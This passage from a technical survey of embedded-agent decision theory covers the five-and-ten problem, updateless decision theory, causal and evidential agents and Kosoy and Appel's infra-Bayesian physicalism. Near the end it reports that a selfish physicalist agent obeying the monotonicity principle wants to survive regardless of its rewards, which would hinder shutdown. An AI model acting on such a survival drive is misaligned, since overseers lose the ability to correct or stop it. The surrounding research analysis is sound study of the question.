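If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, since $10 is plainly better. But let $P$ be the sentence "if $A$ returns 5, then $U$ returns 5, and if $A$ returns 10, then $U$ returns 0". We can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
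2. The agent then finds this proof, or finds another proof that favors the $5 first. Either way, it takes the $5.
3. $U$ therefore returns 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can follow steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this conditional statement.
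6. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$.
7. So $P$ has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The statement the agent proved, "If $A$ returns 10, then $U$ returns 0", is true because $A$ never returns 10. But the agent treats it as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10, which a logical conditional doesn't provide. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find this proof.

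The agent could instead accept the first proof it finds that gives a payoff for each action, and take the better action. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove in this world. But if we replace $U$ with a more complicated program that does the same thing, the proof of the correct payoffs becomes long while the spurious proof barely grows, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

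Another suggestion is that a real agent can never be certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. This avoids the division of zero by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to come with the other effects of the damage, so it keeps going left.

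We could also force the agent to take random actions occasionally, so that it learns their results from experience. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it could treat the random cases as special and learn nothing general from them. Even then, an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. For example, the agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is beneficial. If it then planned to steal regularly, the interviewer would see this in the code and reject the agent.

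People looking at the problem from outside can easily see that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we can imagine putting a different agent into the problem. We have already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and everything else, with a gap where the agent goes.

### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, leave the choice to whoever writes the agent's first program. From then on, the world computes the agent and may rewrite it. They drop the distinction between actions and percepts and describe the agent only by the bits in some region of the world. The best initial program is

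$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

where the value $V$ satisfies

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The terms have these meanings:

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's region at time $t$. The designers install $\pi_1$, and everything later is what the world has made of it. $\pi_{<t}$ is the history of the region before time $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is its history up to and including $t$.
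- $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits. This limit applies only to the initial program.
- $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$. It covers the agent's own calculations, faults in its hardware and anything that outside objects do to it.
- $u$ is the utility of the region's history, between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.

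Orseau and Ring give an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent contains a certain pattern, its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can hit the heart and destroy it.

For example, suppose the designers have two candidate programs, and the weights for the world's successive steps are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. One program does nothing, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9, so the program's value is 0.09 + 0.0729 + …, or about 0.47. The other program builds a shield. This has a 20% chance of destroying the heart in the first step, but a heart that survives is safe after that, so the program's value is 0.8. The designers should therefore install the shield builder. The program itself doesn't have to contain the utility function or know why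 it builds a shield.

The region can also grow to cover the whole world after the first step. The utility function might then count all the live cells in the grid, which is a goal about the world rather than about the agent.

This framework covers several cases that AIXI can't represent. A magnet that corrupts the robot's record of past percepts is one more way for the world to change $\pi_t$. The framework also covers an agent that overheats from thinking too long, because the world performs the agent's calculations and determines how much it can compute. The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise for the designers, who compare programs by what would happen in the world if each were run. Whether the best program reasons about itself depends on whether that helps.

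Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment. But then the programmers also need a way to think about programs they will not install, and the formula doesn't provide one.

Soares objects that the formula requires a distribution $\rho$ that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how an agent inside a world should form its beliefs. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted to include what people know, but concede that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$.

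Wyeth and Hutter accept that the proposal seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The formula ranks every short enough program, including programs that do nothing, but doesn't show what a good program would look like. Orseau and Ring also show that when the environment has access to the agent's code, no agent can do well in every environment, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

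### Choosing the output of a program

In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent chooses what its own program returns. The agent is a program $S$ whose input $X$ contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output $Y$. To choose, it considers what follows if $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$, rather than what its body would cause by moving differently.

Some of the consequences are purely mathematical. Every program that runs $S$ on $X$ as a subroutine will receive $Y$. If another program $S'$ always gives the same output as $S$, then $S'$ will also return $Y$ on $X$, even if its code is different.

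The physical world enters as a program that contains $S$. The agent has a list of world programs $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that it cares about. An *execution history* $E_i$ is a record of everything that happens when $P_i$ runs, and the utility function $U$ scores all these histories together. The agent's output is

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_{E_1, E_2, \dots} P_Y(E_1, E_2, \dots)\, U(E_1, E_2, \dots)$$

where $P_Y$ is the probability that the programs run in these ways if $S$ returns $Y$. The utility function can therefore depend on whether a simulated lamp is lit, even if no copy of the agent ever perceives the lamp.

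The proposal later became known as *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, because the agent doesn't use its input to eliminate worlds. It can ignore any world that its output for $X$ doesn't affect, which often leads to the same decisions as Bayes's rule. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. To get the best average score, it should give red a probability equal to the share of the remaining balls that are red, as a Bayesian would.

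The results differ when an output affects worlds in which the agent receives a different input. In *counterfactual mugging*, the agent starts with $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $10,000, but only if a reliable predictor expects that the agent would have paid after heads.

| Output when asked to pay | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
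|---|---|---|---|
| pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that has seen heads and updated on it considers only the heads column, so it refuses. UDT compares the averages and pays.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But Bob is good at predicting Alice. If her policy is to show low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. She accepts a loss on low cards to reduce her loss on high ones, as an agent following UDT would.

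Dai's formula doesn't specify how to calculate $P_Y$, which is a large gap. He assigns the calculation to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which he presents as a placeholder. If the subroutine searches for proofs about what follows from each output, the five-and-ten problem can return.

A comment on *What Program Are You* explains why supposing that your decision process outputs an action differs from observing it do so. If you saw a machine equivalent to your decision process choose an action, you could infer that the action had the higher expected utility, and that whatever facts made it so were true. An agent that drew the same inference from supposing an action would find a reason to favor every action it considered.

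Dai also leaves open how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT follows the plan that would have seemed best in advance, which makes sense only if the agent could foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world will sometimes think of possibilities it had never considered.

### Two copies with the same percept

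Suppose a building has two identical rooms with a robot in each. Both robots run $S$, have the same memories and have just received the percept 1. Each can press a button or leave it alone. A lamp in the hall lights only if both press. The lit lamp is worth 10, and each press uses electricity worth 1. Both robots aim to maximize the total for the building.

| What the robots do | Total value |
|---|---|
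| both press | 8 |
| one presses | −1 |
| neither presses | 0 |

One kind of agent treats its copy's action as fixed but unknown. If it thinks the copy will press with probability $q$, it expects $8q - (1-q) = 9q - 1$ from pressing and $-q$ from not pressing, so it presses only if $q$ is above 0.1. If it starts with $q = 0.05$, it does not press. Its copy reasons the same way, so the lamp stays dark, and each robot has correctly predicted that the other would not press.

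A UDT agent looks at the world program and finds that the program runs $S$ on the input 1 twice. Both calls must return the same output, so the agent treats the two outputs as one. The total is 8 if $S$ returns "press" and 0 if it returns "don't press", so the agent presses without needing to estimate $q$.

The first agent could argue that it should have set $q$ higher, since it knows that the other robot is a copy. But the right value of $q$ depends on what the agent is about to do, which is what it is trying to decide. Some beliefs about how an agent's decision relates to other agents' decisions are true if the agents believe them. *Anthropic Decision Theory* calls these "self-confirming linkings". For example, if both robots believe that their outputs will match, both press, and the belief is true.

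It is less clear how an agent should treat a robot that is only similar to it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's control over another should fall off sharply as the correlation between them weakens, but they don't know how to calculate this.

The original version of UDT can also have trouble if the copies receive different percepts. Suppose one robot sees 1, the other sees 0, and the lamp lights only if exactly one of them presses. The best output for 1 depends on the output for 0, and the agent has no rule for choosing them together. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes Dai's improved version, UDT1.1. An agent using UDT1.1 chooses a whole table of outputs, such as "press on 1, don't press on 0", and then gives the output listed for its own input. Both robots run the same program, so they choose the same table and exactly one of them presses.

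### Actions as evidence

UDT doesn't specify how to calculate its probabilities. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with an agent that already has a probability model $\mu$ of its world, including its own actions. The model has a hidden state $s$, which may contain facts about the agent that the agent can't observe. These facts can influence what the agent does, so an action may be evidence about $s$ as well as a way to affect the world.

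The classic example is *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

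Everitt and colleagues also discuss a case that favors causal reasoning. A parasite makes people ill and makes them more likely to pet cats. The agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose half of all agents have the parasite, and that 80% of infected agents pet kittens but only 20% of the others do. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

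| Theory | Chance of the parasite if the agent pets | Chance if it doesn't | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidential | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |
| causal | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |

The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Petting doesn't cause the parasite, so the causal agent pets the kitten.

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the next action and $\pi$ the policy the agent plans to follow until its last cycle, the theories differ in how the agent assesses the hidden state before predicting the next percept:

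| Theory | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| sequential causal | $\mu(s \mid h)$ |
| sequential action-evidential | $\mu(s \mid ha)$ |
| sequential policy-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h, \pi)$ |

All three count past actions as evidence. Whether the agent considers one action or a whole policy can matter a great deal for an evidential agent, but it makes no difference for the causal agent, which doesn't treat its planned actions as evidence.

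Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't, it may come across a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't use that evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

A causal agent can sometimes avoid its loss in Newcomb's problem by committing early to taking one box. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. The fine makes taking both boxes $1,000 worse than taking one, so the predictor expects the agent to take one, and the agent ends up with about $700,000. The evidential agents take one box without the contract, so they save the $300,000.

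Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility their agents get. They conclude that neither approach is the final answer, because the causal agent does worse in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do worse in the parasite problems. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers it rational to take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both are transparent, since that guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who take one box usually leave richer.

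The causal theory also depends on the hidden states in the agent's model, which the probabilities of actions and percepts don't determine. In the parasite example, we could merge the infected and healthy states into a single hidden state and treat illness as a chance event that correlates with petting. Every action and percept would keep the same probability, and the evidential agents would choose as before. But the causal agent would stop petting kittens, because with only one hidden state its beliefs always match those of the action-evidential agent. A causal agent therefore needs a model of what lies behind its percepts, while an evidential agent only needs to predict actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does.

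All three agents avoid the 0/0 because the model must give every action a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant's objection that the unlikely action may be one the agent would take only if its circuits were damaged applies here. Everitt and colleagues also concede that their agents don't model the environment as containing themselves. If two robots run the same program, the model may include a correlation between their actions, but the theory doesn't derive it from the shared program.

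### Which object is the agent?

Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Naturalized induction* that evidential and causal decision theory both depend on which physical objects count as the agent. To update on an observation, the agent has to know which possible worlds contain an instance of itself making that observation.

He gives two examples with similar agents who share the same goals. In one, both agents live in the same world, in separate rooms. Agent 1's button adds 1 to the total utility, and agent 2's button subtracts 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you. In the other example, the agents live in two possible worlds, only one of which is real. The table shows the expected value of pressing compared with not pressing, assuming the agents always act alike and you consider the positions you might be in equally likely.

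| Situation | Theory | If agent 2 counts as you | If agent 2 doesn't count as you |
|---|---|---|---|
| both agents in one world | causal | −24.5 | +1 |
| both agents in one world | evidential | −49 | −49 |
| one agent in each possible world | either | −24.5 | +1 |

When both agents are in one world, the evidential agent refuses to press whether or not agent 2 counts as an instance of it, because pressing is evidence that the other agent presses too. The causal agent's choice does depend on whether agent 2 counts as an instance of it. When the agents are in different possible worlds, the evidential agent's choice also depends on this. Pressing is safe if the agent in the second world is not an instance of the evidential agent, whose own existence then rules that world out, but it is a bad gamble if that agent might be one.

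Oesterheld doubts that there is always a fact about whether a physical process runs a particular algorithm. Comparing a process's outputs with the agent's isn't enough to establish this, because different algorithms can have identical outputs. Merge sort and insertion sort, for example, put any list in the same order by different steps. A commenter inferred that if there is no fact about which agents exist, there may be no objectively correct decision theory either. Oesterheld was inclined to agree, and compared decision theories to priors and goals, which also can't be justified from nothing.

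He proposes a way for an evidential agent to choose without having to find itself among the physical objects in the world. The agent adds an imaginary entity, a "logical zombie", to every possible world. The zombie runs the agent's program and has no physical effect on anything. The agent then reasons as if it were the zombie, and considers only how the zombie's choices correlate with events in each world.

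The drawback is that the agent never uses its own existence as evidence. In the example with two possible worlds, it refuses to press even if the second world obviously contains nothing that runs its program. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and adds that the proposal may inherit the five-and-ten problem. The proposal also fails for an ordinary causal agent, because an entity with no physical effects would be indifferent between all its actions.

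A commenter replied that the original UDT already works in much this way. It computes what follows from the output of $S$ without first having to identify which object is the agent. In Dai's examples, however, the world programs contain explicit calls to $S$. A description of particles contains no such calls, so we still need a rule for which particle motions depend on the output of $S$. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform is an attempt to provide one.

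## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism find the agent inside a physical hypothesis?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021, the agent's hypotheses describe a physical world without singling out the agent or its camera. The agent knows its own source code, and it works out whether each hypothetical world runs that code and, if so, on which inputs. If a world runs the code on the percept 1, the agent should expect to see a 1 there.

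### Beliefs that leave some probabilities open

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory represents beliefs that don't amount to exact probabilities. The agent has a set of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of a single one, and it judges each policy by the worst case in that set, as in Wyeth and Hutter's treatment of missing probability.

Kosoy told Filan that the purpose is to avoid relying on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent inside a world is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete description of the world. It also can't simulate a predictor that is simulating it.

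One of her examples is a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a rule the agent can learn, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule it has considered. A Bayesian agent has to give the odd bits some probability anyway, and this can ruin its beliefs about the even bits. With invented numbers:

| | Share of even bits that are 1 | Share of odd bits that are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis A | 60% | 50% |
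| hypothesis B | 50% | 70% |
| the truth | 60% | 90% |

Hypothesis A is exactly right about the even bits. But B is closer to the truth about the odd bits, so after 20 typical bits of each kind the agent favors B by about 100 to 1.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that 60% of the even bits are 1 and leave the odd bits completely open, so it can't be wrong about the odd bits. Averaging over all patterns of odd bits would produce a single distribution, with the same weakness as before. The set also guarantees that if the true environment is in it, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case figure. That figure may be low, because the agent plans as if an adversary chose the odd bits.

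Kosoy and Appel count losses instead of utilities, so their agent looks for the policy whose highest expected loss is smallest.

### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

A physicalist hypothesis covers both the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world. The theory fixes a finite list of programs, and a *computational universe* is any assignment of outputs to them. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025), the result of 7×9 might be 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. Nearly all computational universes are mathematically false. The agent considers them because it can't run every program, and because we can only ask whether the physical world depends on an output if that output could have been different.

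Let $\Gamma$ be the set of computational universes and $\Phi$ a set of physical states, where a state may be the whole history of a world. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a credal set over pairs $(y, x)$, with $y$ from $\Gamma$ and $x$ from $\Phi$. A hypothesis can therefore connect mathematics to physics, for example by pairing every universe in which a certain program outputs 1 with physical states in which a lamp is lit.

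Different hypotheses can use different sets of physical states. One might describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, which can depend on how simple its physical description is. Simple laws of physics can therefore get a high weight, because the description doesn't have to include a long bridge rule. The need for that rule was Kosoy's main complaint about agents like AIXI.

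### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* uses such a hypothesis to infer which programs the physical world runs. It adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish. If every universe in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the physical world determines that output, and the theory counts the program as running. If they give different outputs, nothing in the physical world depends on which one is correct, and the program isn't fully running.

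A distribution over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The set $\alpha$ always contains $y$, so the correct outputs are among those the physical world allows.
2. Take any rule that replaces computational universes with others. Apply it to $y$, discard the cases where the new universe lies outside $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

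The replacement rule tests whether the physical world is independent of which universe in $\alpha$ is the actual one. If so, exchanging one of these universes for another must give a combination of mathematics and physics that the agent already considered possible.

The distributions here may add up to less than 1, because discarding cases removes probability. Kosoy and Appel call them *contributions*. If a belief set contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one.

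The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. The agent has no opinion about the output, but it knows how likely the lamp is to be lit in each case:

| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Most that can be independent of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| lit | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from the replacement rule. Let $u$ be the probability that the lamp is dark and the program is not running. If we replace every output with 0, $u$ cannot exceed 0.8, the probability of a dark lamp under the hypothesis when the output is 0. If we replace every output with 1, the limit is 0.3, so $u$ is at most 0.3. The same reasoning limits the probability of a lit lamp without the program to 0.2. Adding the two limits, the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.5.

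The general formula uses the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8-0.3| + |0.2-0.7|\big) = 0.5, \qquad \Pr(\text{not running}) \le 1-d = 0.5$$

These numbers would fit a mechanism in which, half the time, a computer runs the program and lights the lamp if the output is 1. The rest of the time, a random device leaves the lamp dark with probability 0.6. If the lamp behaved the same way for both outputs, $d$ would be 0, and the program might never run. If the lamp always matched the output, $d$ would be 1, and the program would certainly run.

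The transform gives only an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running. The program might run all the time, because a closer look at the lamp could show that tiny vibrations in its filament depend on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel want added detail about the world to narrow the agent's beliefs and never contradict them, so they can't rule out programs that such detail might reveal.

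### Why the theory needs sets

With ordinary probabilities, the transform stops being informative. Suppose the lamp ignores the program, and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly one half. If we replace every output with 0, then 0 gets a probability of 1, which isn't the agent's belief, so the test fails. The transform then treats the program as running even though nothing depends on it. The same happens, more or less, to every program on the list.

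A credal set that doesn't constrain the output contains a distribution that assigns probability 1 to output 0 and another that assigns probability 1 to output 1. Replacing the outputs turns one member of the set into another, so the test succeeds.

So an agent that is certain of a program's output always counts that program as running. An agent that knows 2 + 2 = 4 considers only computational universes where this is true, so it counts the sum as settled in every physical state. The programs a world runs therefore seem to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world. Once the agent has learned the output, its memory depends on that output, and other agents who understand it should also count the output as settled. Kosoy and Appel leave a formal treatment of this question open.

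The theory also has an unusually broad notion of running a program. Ogren notes that a 7-by-9 grid of 63 objects counts as computing 7×9. If two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs both or neither. Oesterheld used merge sort and insertion sort to question whether there is a fact about which algorithm a process runs. The theory avoids his question by not distinguishing between them, so if the world runs one, it also runs the other. Someone who thinks the steps of a calculation matter, for instance to whether it is conscious, would want a finer distinction.

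### Finding the agent by its source code

The list of programs includes the agent's own program $G$ on every history it might receive. Suppose, for example, that a robot gets a single percept, 0 or 1, and then presses a switch or leaves it alone. There are four computational universes, one for each way $G$ might respond. In a certain hypothetical world, a computer runs $G$ on the percept 1 and an arm carries out the result:

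| Universe | $G$ on percept 0 | $G$ on percept 1 | The arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leave | leave | stays still |
| 2 | leave | press | moves |
| 3 | press | leave | stays still |
| 4 | press | press | moves |

If the arm moves, only universes 2 and 4 fit. $G$ presses on percept 1 in both, but its response to percept 0 differs between them. So the world runs $G$ on percept 1, and nothing in it shows that it runs $G$ on percept 0. If the arm stays still, only universes 1 and 3 fit, and the conclusion is the same. The agent has learned what it would see in this world without using a rule that picks out a camera and translates its signals.

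The agent chooses a policy for all percepts in advance, much like an agent using updateless decision theory. In this world, its response to a 0 makes no difference, so the world has no influence on that response, and the agent doesn't have to delete the world if it sees a 0. Likewise, a world that doesn't run $G$ at all has no influence on any of the agent's choices.

The agent can therefore use theories of its own origin. A hypothesis in which a factory is likely to build a machine running $G$ influences the agent's policy more than one in which such a machine is a rare accident. But if a world is so large that it runs $G$ on every possible history, everything happens there whatever the agent does, so for most loss functions that world also has little influence on the policy.

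The theory also addresses Kosoy's towel example. Kosoy and Appel estimate that making physics change when one camera goes black would lengthen a physicalist hypothesis by about the length of the agent's source code, rather than by a few bits. They also expect the simulators in Christiano's argument to lose their main advantage, because the true hypothesis no longer has the added complexity of a bridge. A simulation can still fool the agent, but it should not seem overwhelmingly more likely than the real world.

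However, the hypothesis must already specify how physics depends on programs, because the bridge transform doesn't create that dependence. In the table, we supplied it by stating how the arm would behave in each universe. For a world made of particles, the hypothesis has to specify how the particles would move if $G$ returned something other than its actual output. The theory lets the agent express such beliefs and draw conclusions from them, but nobody has proved that the agent could learn them.

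### Judging a policy

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps only the contributions in which $G$ does what $\pi$ prescribes, and takes the worst expected loss among them:

$$\text{Loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{y,\alpha} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha)$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the remaining contributions, and $L$ is the loss function. The physical states no longer appear in the calculation, but they were used earlier to determine how $y$ and $\alpha$ are related.

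This step also depends on using sets. Suppose pressing the switch leads to a loss of 1 and leaving it alone leads to a loss of 9. An agent with a single distribution might be 95% sure that it will press the switch.

| Policy | Loss with a single distribution | Loss with no opinion about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| press | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 1 |
| leave | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 | 9 |

With the single distribution, leaving the switch alone looks better only because the agent considers it unlikely, so its loss is weighted by a smaller probability. Rescaling would fix this case, but it would again require dividing zero by zero for an action the agent is certain not to take. A set that leaves the policy open contains a complete distribution for each policy, so the agent compares losses of 1 and 9 and presses the switch.

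In one departure from updateless decision theory, Kosoy and Appel require $G$ to follow $\pi$ only on *real* histories, whereas an updateless agent takes responsibility for its program's output on every input. A history is real if the world also runs $G$ on each earlier part of it, with the recorded actions as the results. Suppose someone starts a copy of the robot with false memories of ten years in a laboratory. The world never ran $G$ on the earlier parts of those memories, so the history isn't real, and $G$ doesn't have to follow $\pi$ on it.

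They exclude such histories because an agent must trust its memory to learn. They also assume the agent has a reliable computer for running programs, and they exclude histories in which that computer reports a wrong result. They call the definition tentative. In its favor, they prove that it depends only on what the policy does after histories that the policy could produce.

A computational universe has only one entry for $G$ on a given history, however many machines run $G$. In the building with two identical robots, changing that entry changes what both robots do, so the agent can see that both will press if it presses. Predictors work similarly, since an accurate prediction depends on the same entry. But Kosoy told Filan that predictors don't by themselves require physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent with an ordinary Cartesian boundary can already handle them, and its behavior roughly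 matches what functional decision theory (a relative of updateless decision theory) recommends.

Kosoy and Appel also check their theory against the older framework by translating hypotheses about percepts and actions into physicalist ones and proving that every policy keeps the same loss. The proof assumes that the world runs the agent only on histories that really occur. If a predictor simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, a selfish physicalist agent may count the simulation as part of its own experience, and the two frameworks can disagree.

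### Losses for things nobody observes

The loss function can't depend directly on the physical state, because each hypothesis may describe physics in different terms. This is de Blanc's ontological crisis again. Designers could add a translation from every hypothesis's physics into the goal's terms, but that would be another bridge rule. A short exception could then tie the laws of physics to something simple only in the goal's terms, such as all paperclips being red.

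Kosoy and Appel instead assign losses to computations. The loss function $L(y,\alpha)$ depends on the outputs of programs and on which of those outputs the physical world determines. Both arguments have the same form in every hypothesis, whether it describes atoms or fields.

For example, an agent might want as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life, the grid of cells from Orseau and Ring's example. A cell's next state depends on the 3-by-3 block around it, so its state $t$ steps later depends on a block of $(2t+1)^2$ cells, which is 25 cells for two steps. The list of programs includes those that calculate a cell's later state from such a block.

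A region of the grid's history counts as real if it meets these conditions:

- It includes everything in the past that its cells depend on. If it contains a cell at step 2, it also contains 9 cells at step 1 and 25 at step 0.
- The physical world settles the outputs of the programs that calculate its later cells from its earlier ones, and those outputs match the region.

The agent then chooses the real region that guarantees the smallest loss, assuming the worst about everything outside it. This definition doesn't refer to percepts, so a glider counts even if no camera ever records it, as long as the world runs the calculation that contains it.

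Soares's diamond maximizer could work the same way. Its designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as classical chemistry or a simple form of quantum mechanics. A history containing diamond counts as real if the actual world runs the calculation that would produce that history in the chosen theory. The actual world may obey different and deeper laws, as long as its behavior determines the outputs of that calculation. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend the method to theories that involve chance.

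This is an answer to ontology identification, but it commits designers to the view that value belongs to computations. On that view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a diamond is as valuable as a diamond, so a diamond maximizer might prefer to build computers. Designers who wanted only physical diamonds would have to distinguish them from simulated ones by which programs run. The view is easier to accept for goals about minds, since many people already think that an accurate simulation of a person would be a person.

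### Why more computation must always be better

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. This has a strange effect when combined with worst-case evaluation. Suppose a program $Q$ simulates someone in pain, and the designers want the agent to prevent the world from running $Q$.

| What the world does | Loss the designers chose | Loss that guides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs $Q$ | 5 | 5 |
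| doesn't run $Q$ | 0 | 5 |

Even if the agent destroys every computer that could run $Q$, it still believes $Q$ might be running somewhere in the fine detail of the world. The worst case is 5 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to act.

Kosoy and Appel prove that this holds in general. The agent behaves as if each situation had the highest loss of any situation in which the world settles at least as many facts about programs. They therefore require loss functions to obey the *monotonicity principle*, under which the loss may never increase when the world settles more such facts. Roughly, this means that running more programs never makes a universe worse.

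Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose red has a loss of 7 and green a loss of 2.

| Experiences that occur | Loss |
|---|---|
| neither | at least 7 |
| red only | 7 |
| green only | 2 |
| both, in separate copies | at most 2 |

Under the principle, not existing must be at least as bad for an agent as being in the red room, the worse of the two. Adding a copy in the red room also can't make things worse for an agent that already has a copy in the green one.

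For selfish agents with longer lives, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

$$L(y,\alpha) = \min_{h}\ \max_{d}\ L_0(d)$$

where $h$ ranges over the histories that the agent really experiences, $d$ over the complete lives that could begin with $h$, and $L_0$ gives the loss of a complete life. If the agent dies halfway, the maximum assigns it the worst life that could have followed. If it has several copies, the minimum picks out the best-off copy. With copies whose losses are 3 and 9, the agent's loss is 3, and it doesn't matter how much the other copy suffers.

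Other formulas are possible, but any selfish loss function that obeys the principle must rank death as the worst outcome and never count an extra copy of the agent as a harm. Unlike AIXI, a selfish physicalist agent therefore wants to survive no matter what numbers its designers assign to the rewards. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a disadvantage if people want to be able to shut it down. If the agent cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another world can never be bad on balance, however miserable its inhabitants are.

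### Responses to monotonicity

Kosoy and Appel find these results odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They discuss four responses and find it most plausible that perfect physicalists would obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our evolution did not require us to be, and it took people centuries to stop treating their own minds as special. We might then need a theory of agents that see themselves as special but live in a physical universe, perhaps with an extra hypothesis about which copy "I" will turn out to be.

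They think it somewhat less likely that the formalism itself is wrong. An easy repair is to keep only the possibilities in which the world runs as few programs as it can. They expected this to interfere with learning, because new information would no longer always narrow the agent's beliefs.

They also suggest that an agent can never be sure what follows death, since it has never died. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it may rank death above the worst possible life. A preference for death over suffering would then be a belief that death isn't the end. This doesn't seem to describe someone who wants to stop existing and fully expects to. Their least favored response is to accept the principle as correct, whatever its consequences.

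They argue that the practical harm might be small. If an AI system learned a user's preferences and then applied the monotone version of them, it would choose wrongly between destroying everything and a future worse than destruction, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. They find it more troubling that an AI that had to compromise between several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. The monotone loss function wouldn't count those as harm.

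### Ogren's revision

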